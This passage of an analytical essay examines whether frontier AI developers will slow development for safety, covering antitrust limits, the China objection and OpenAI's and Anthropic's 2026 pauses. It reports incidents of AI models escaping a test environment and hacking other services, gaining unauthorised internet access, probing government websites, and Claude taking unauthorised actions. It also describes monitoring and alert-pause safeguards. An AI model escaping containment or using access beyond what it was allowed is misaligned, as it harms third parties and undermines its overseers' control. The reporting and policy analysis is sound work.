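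Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the petition, also names antitrust as an obstacle. Antitrust law generally lets companies lobby for regulation together, and each can adopt a waiting period on its own and hope that the others follow. Agreeing on how to test models is probably legally safer than agreeing on how fast to improve them. Lehane wants to explore what the companies can build voluntarily, which would include the common measurements and incident reporting that OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for. A joint limit on the pace of development would probably need a law, or at least a government-run process.

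So antitrust law blocks the most direct way out of the dilemma but leaves the indirect ones. This also slightly weakens Sacks's challenge to the companies to slow down voluntarily. Each may do so alone, but the law discourages them from assuring one another that they will all slow down, which would reduce each company's risk of falling behind.

### The objection that China would gain

A law that bound every American company would still not bind Chinese ones. In September, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, and Berkowitz notes that nobody in China was similarly changing their mind. Amodei accepts part of this objection. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, and that if they slow down more than that, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

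He estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The waiting period he recommends would fit within it, though Lifland's highest estimate of the delay, five months, would use up most of a six-month lead. The extra year or two he hoped to gain for alignment research would not fit. To get that much time, the United States would have to slow China down as well, or reach an agreement with it.

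Amodei favours slowing China down by tightening controls on advanced chips, and supports three further bills for that purpose. Chips give governments a practical way to control AI development, because frontier training needs large numbers of them in data centres that are hard to hide. But export controls could make an agreement harder to reach if China sees them as an attempt to keep it permanently behind.

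Some experts suggest a treaty like those on nuclear weapons, in which each side accepts limits and lets the other verify them. No such treaty exists, and the petition's signers say the tools to verify one don't exist either. Without those tools, each country is in the position Anthropic describes in its policy, willing to be careful if it is safely ahead or can see that everyone else is careful too.

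## What happened when developers slowed down in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American developers, each slowed parts of their work and gave safety as the reason. Their decisions are the most direct evidence so far of what frontier developers do when safety measures take time. The table lists the main slowdowns.

| Slowdown | What stopped | How long | Reported trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
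| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Part of the training of its newest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | A cyberattack by its models, and a new model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI, late September | Training of its most capable models | Less than a week | A model's unauthorised internet access |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | None |
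| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | None |

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. On 7 August, the company concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have "Critical" hacking abilities, the top danger level in its Preparedness Framework. It halted some work on Astra. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

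OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. At the time of publication, OpenAI's largest planned run of this training was still on hold, as were many Astra jobs that it had not yet moved to more secure systems.

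Much of OpenAI kept working, and smaller training runs continued. The company said in a newsletter that the slowdown was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". But Mia Glaese, who leads its safety and alignment research, said in an interview quoted by Forkast, "We are very far from everything running back to normal."

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development for safety reasons. The pause kept OpenAI's promise for models at the Critical level, even though it delayed the company's work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September, only about four weeks after halting work on it, and still rated its cybersecurity risk as critical. The new safeguards may have been ready by then, or the company may have felt unable to hold back such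 a strong model any longer, and the dates fit both explanations.

OpenAI says meeting its new security standards involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". Forlini reports an outside estimate that the computing power used to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI, but the estimate excludes the value of the lost time.

OpenAI's new monitoring is a continuing expense. The company estimates that it takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. If half of a company's computing needed this monitoring, its total computing use would rise by about 10%. A company can buy more chips to cover that increase, but it can't make up for a pause that way.

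Monitoring can also cause short delays. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they receive a top-priority alert and can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A safeguard like this takes time only when something looks wrong, so it should be easier to adopt under competition than a fixed waiting period.

Anthropic did not match the pause. On 14 August, a week after the news about Astra, it said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules.

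By early September Anthropic had paused some training after all, but only after its own model, Claude, took unauthorised actions. That incident seems to have influenced Anthropic more than its rival's example did. Fortune (2026) described the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers would leave.

### OpenAI's six days in September

In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. The company announced the pause hours after disclosing, on Friday 25 September, that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, adds that the company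 expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company used the break to strengthen its defences, had teams of AI agents test them, and fixed the flaws the agents found. If all the affected training stopped on 25 September and restarted together, the pause lasted six days.

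OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks after it happened. During those weeks, a rival that had decided to slow down for as long as OpenAI did would have been slowing down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lag like this can make pacing collapse.

In its essay of 30 November, OpenAI says that this pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that developers must make such decisions without knowing whether their rivals hold themselves to equal standards. The second claim is plainly true, as OpenAI's own late announcement shows. The first is harder to judge. A six-day pause is short when the leading developers are a few months apart, but large training runs may take time to restart, and some of the August restrictions may still have been slowing research. OpenAI also had a reason to emphasise the disadvantage, since it was arguing for common rules.

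### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. In a passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company wanted better alignment and security for this generation "than we had at that time", and that no incident prompted the delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

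Anthropic's security work includes replacing outside components of its software with code written by its own staff, according to Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (2026). This should make the model's weights harder to steal.

Anthropic's customers lose nothing from the delay for now. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay concerns a generation Anthropic hasn't built yet, and that its current models stay on sale. Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. A developer with a strong new product can start the next one late and lose business only when a rival overtakes it.

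The staff transfers may set Anthropic back more than the pretraining delay. Nolan reports that the company has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Judging by the figures for the July petition, Anthropic had about 5,600 employees, so the second group is only about 2% of the company, but it is probably a much larger share of the teams it is leaving. The first group's transfers are also indefinite, whereas the pretraining delay may end in January and could be mistaken for a normal gap between two training runs.

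The 14-day wait, in the wording Häggström quotes, applies only to research aimed at making future models more capable, so Anthropic can use a new model for safety research on the first day. Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier and are therefore subject to the wait.

Häggström finds the proposed wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. Even if Claude went through six more generations once recursive self-improvement took off, he argues, the waits would total only 84 days. Amodei calls the wait a small first step, and The Straits Times reports that it could grow longer over time.

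Amodei says the embedded evaluators Anthropic promised in September have started work. They shouldn't slow research much, but they could notice if Anthropic began pretraining early or used a new model in its research on the third day. If Anthropic let them publish what they saw, rivals wouldn't have to rely only on the company's own statements.

### Why the trigger matters

A pause after an incident is weak evidence about unilateral restraint, because a developer may have good reasons to stop even if it has no rivals. If OpenAI had carried on as before, its models might have attacked another company, and OpenAI could have faced lawsuits, lost customers and prompted stricter laws. It also had repairs to make before it could safely resume.

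An incident can also change how dangerous a developer thinks its own systems are. In the earlier arithmetic, a developer that had an even chance of winning and put the risk at 2% would give up at most one percentage point of that chance for a perfect safeguard. If an incident raised its estimate to 20%, it would give up as much as ten points, so it could decide to pause even if it were just as competitive as before.

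OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that a frontier developer will stop some of its training when its own systems have visibly gone wrong, even though it could investigate without stopping. But the hardest dangers to guard against are those that haven't caused an incident yet, and for some of them the first incident might be a catastrophe.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is a better test of whether a developer will slow down when its competitors may not. According to Amodei, the company could have begun pretraining in November under its old standard but chose to wait, with no assurance that anyone else would. The 14-day rule is also such a test, and in some respects a harder one, because it applies again with every new frontier model.

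A six-week delay is easier to accept when the main rival has also just lost several weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post observes that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. Its two dated pauses add up to nearly three weeks, and its largest run was on hold for longer.

Anthropic's willingness to slow down also has a limit. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and says the company would stop only if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Anthropic has shown that it will accept a delay of weeks, but accepting a delay of a year would be a very different decision.

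### The rise in Anthropic's shares

The roughly 7% rise in Anthropic's shares was only the change in price when the market opened after the announcement. The shares, which began trading on 19 November, had traded on six earlier days, too few to show how much they normally move.

Investors also had other news to think about. Nolan mentions rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Anthropic published research on cryptography that Monday. Amodei's essay also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals, and investors might have welcomed that proposal more than they disliked the delay.

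In any case, a 7% rise is far too large for us to infer from it what six weeks are worth. According to Fudan University, Anthropic's reported listing plans value the company at nearly $1 trillion, so 7% is almost $70 billion. If investors thought the delay would cost the company $5 billion (an invented figure), that alone would lower the share price by about 0.5%, which nobody could have detected within a movement 14 times as large.

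The reaction is still weak evidence against the idea that shareholders would immediately revolt over any delay. To learn more, researchers would need to compare the shares with those of similar companies over many such announcements, but there has been only one.

### Whether rivals slowed down

OpenAI announced its first pause in mid-August, so its rivals had more than three months to respond by early December. Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not known to have delayed a model in that time in response to OpenAI or Anthropic. On 1 December, Gangwar (2026) was still asking in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether anyone else would slow down. Deutscher writes that OpenAI took a similar step to Anthropic's with its next flagship model, but this appears to be the September pause, which came before Anthropic's delay.

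Meta was among the companies that disclosed hacks by their models over the summer, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), so it had its own reason to be careful. Musk and Hassabis both welcomed Amodei's call for pacing in September, but neither is known to have followed it with a delay at his own company.

Developers kept releasing new models quickly. On 18 November, Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, counted Gemini 4 Neon as Google DeepMind's fourth release in seven weeks. Meta introduced its most capable models in October and had added a cheaper one by 9 November.

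OpenAI's behaviour in September was mixed. Days after it began releasing Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

These release dates give no sign that one company's pause persuaded the others to wait, but they are an imperfect guide to how fast companies are working. A slowdown in training might not affect releases for months, since a model released in November may have finished most of its training before anyone called for a slowdown. Some releases are also just smaller or cheaper versions of existing models.

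There is also older evidence that competition shortens safety work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from several months to a few days. The company replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That may be partly true, since computers can run many tests faster than people can, but faster software doesn't help much with problems that emerge only when people spend a long time with a model. None of the four slowdowns in the table includes a minimum testing time before a model's release.

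### Other reasons to slow down

Companies may slow down for reasons that have little to do with safety. OpenAI was short of computing power in September, which Siddiqui links to heavy use of Astra, so it may have given up less by pausing that month than it appeared to. The shortage can't explain the August pause, which came before Astra was on sale.

Anthropic's delay may have coincided with a natural gap between training runs. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause. The chief executive of a listed company can also get into legal trouble for misleading investors. These are good reasons to believe the start date really moved, but they don't show whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready in November, since late chips or unfinished research could also have forced a delay.

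Anthropic's stock market listing is another possible influence. According to Fudan University's analysis, an earlier Anthropic call for a slowdown came days after the company had reportedly filed to go public, so some observers connected its safety advocacy with its valuation. The November delay fits that suspicion less well. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had already raised $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering. The announcement couldn't raise the price of the shares Anthropic had already sold, though a reputation for safety could still help the share price later.

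Politicians were also pressing the companies. American lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in early August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). OpenAI announced its September pause days before companies signed the White House Accord. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes growing calls for new restrictions. A new Congress arrives in January, around the time Anthropic's delay may end.

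Anthropic also faced pressure from critics. Days before its listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and on the day of the listing more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters. If pressure like this produced the delay, the company might speed up again once the pressure eased, but it would also mean that outsiders can make a developer slow down even when its rivals don't.

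Most of what outsiders know about these slowdowns comes from the companies themselves. METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had patched every one that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that the two groups had not verified this. An audited record of how each company used its computing power, like the one Larsen and Dean propose, would show much more clearly what stopped and when it restarted.

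Such a record would still omit delays that companies considered and rejected, because they have no reason to disclose them. The public therefore hears when a developer slows down, but not how often competition leads one to decide against it.
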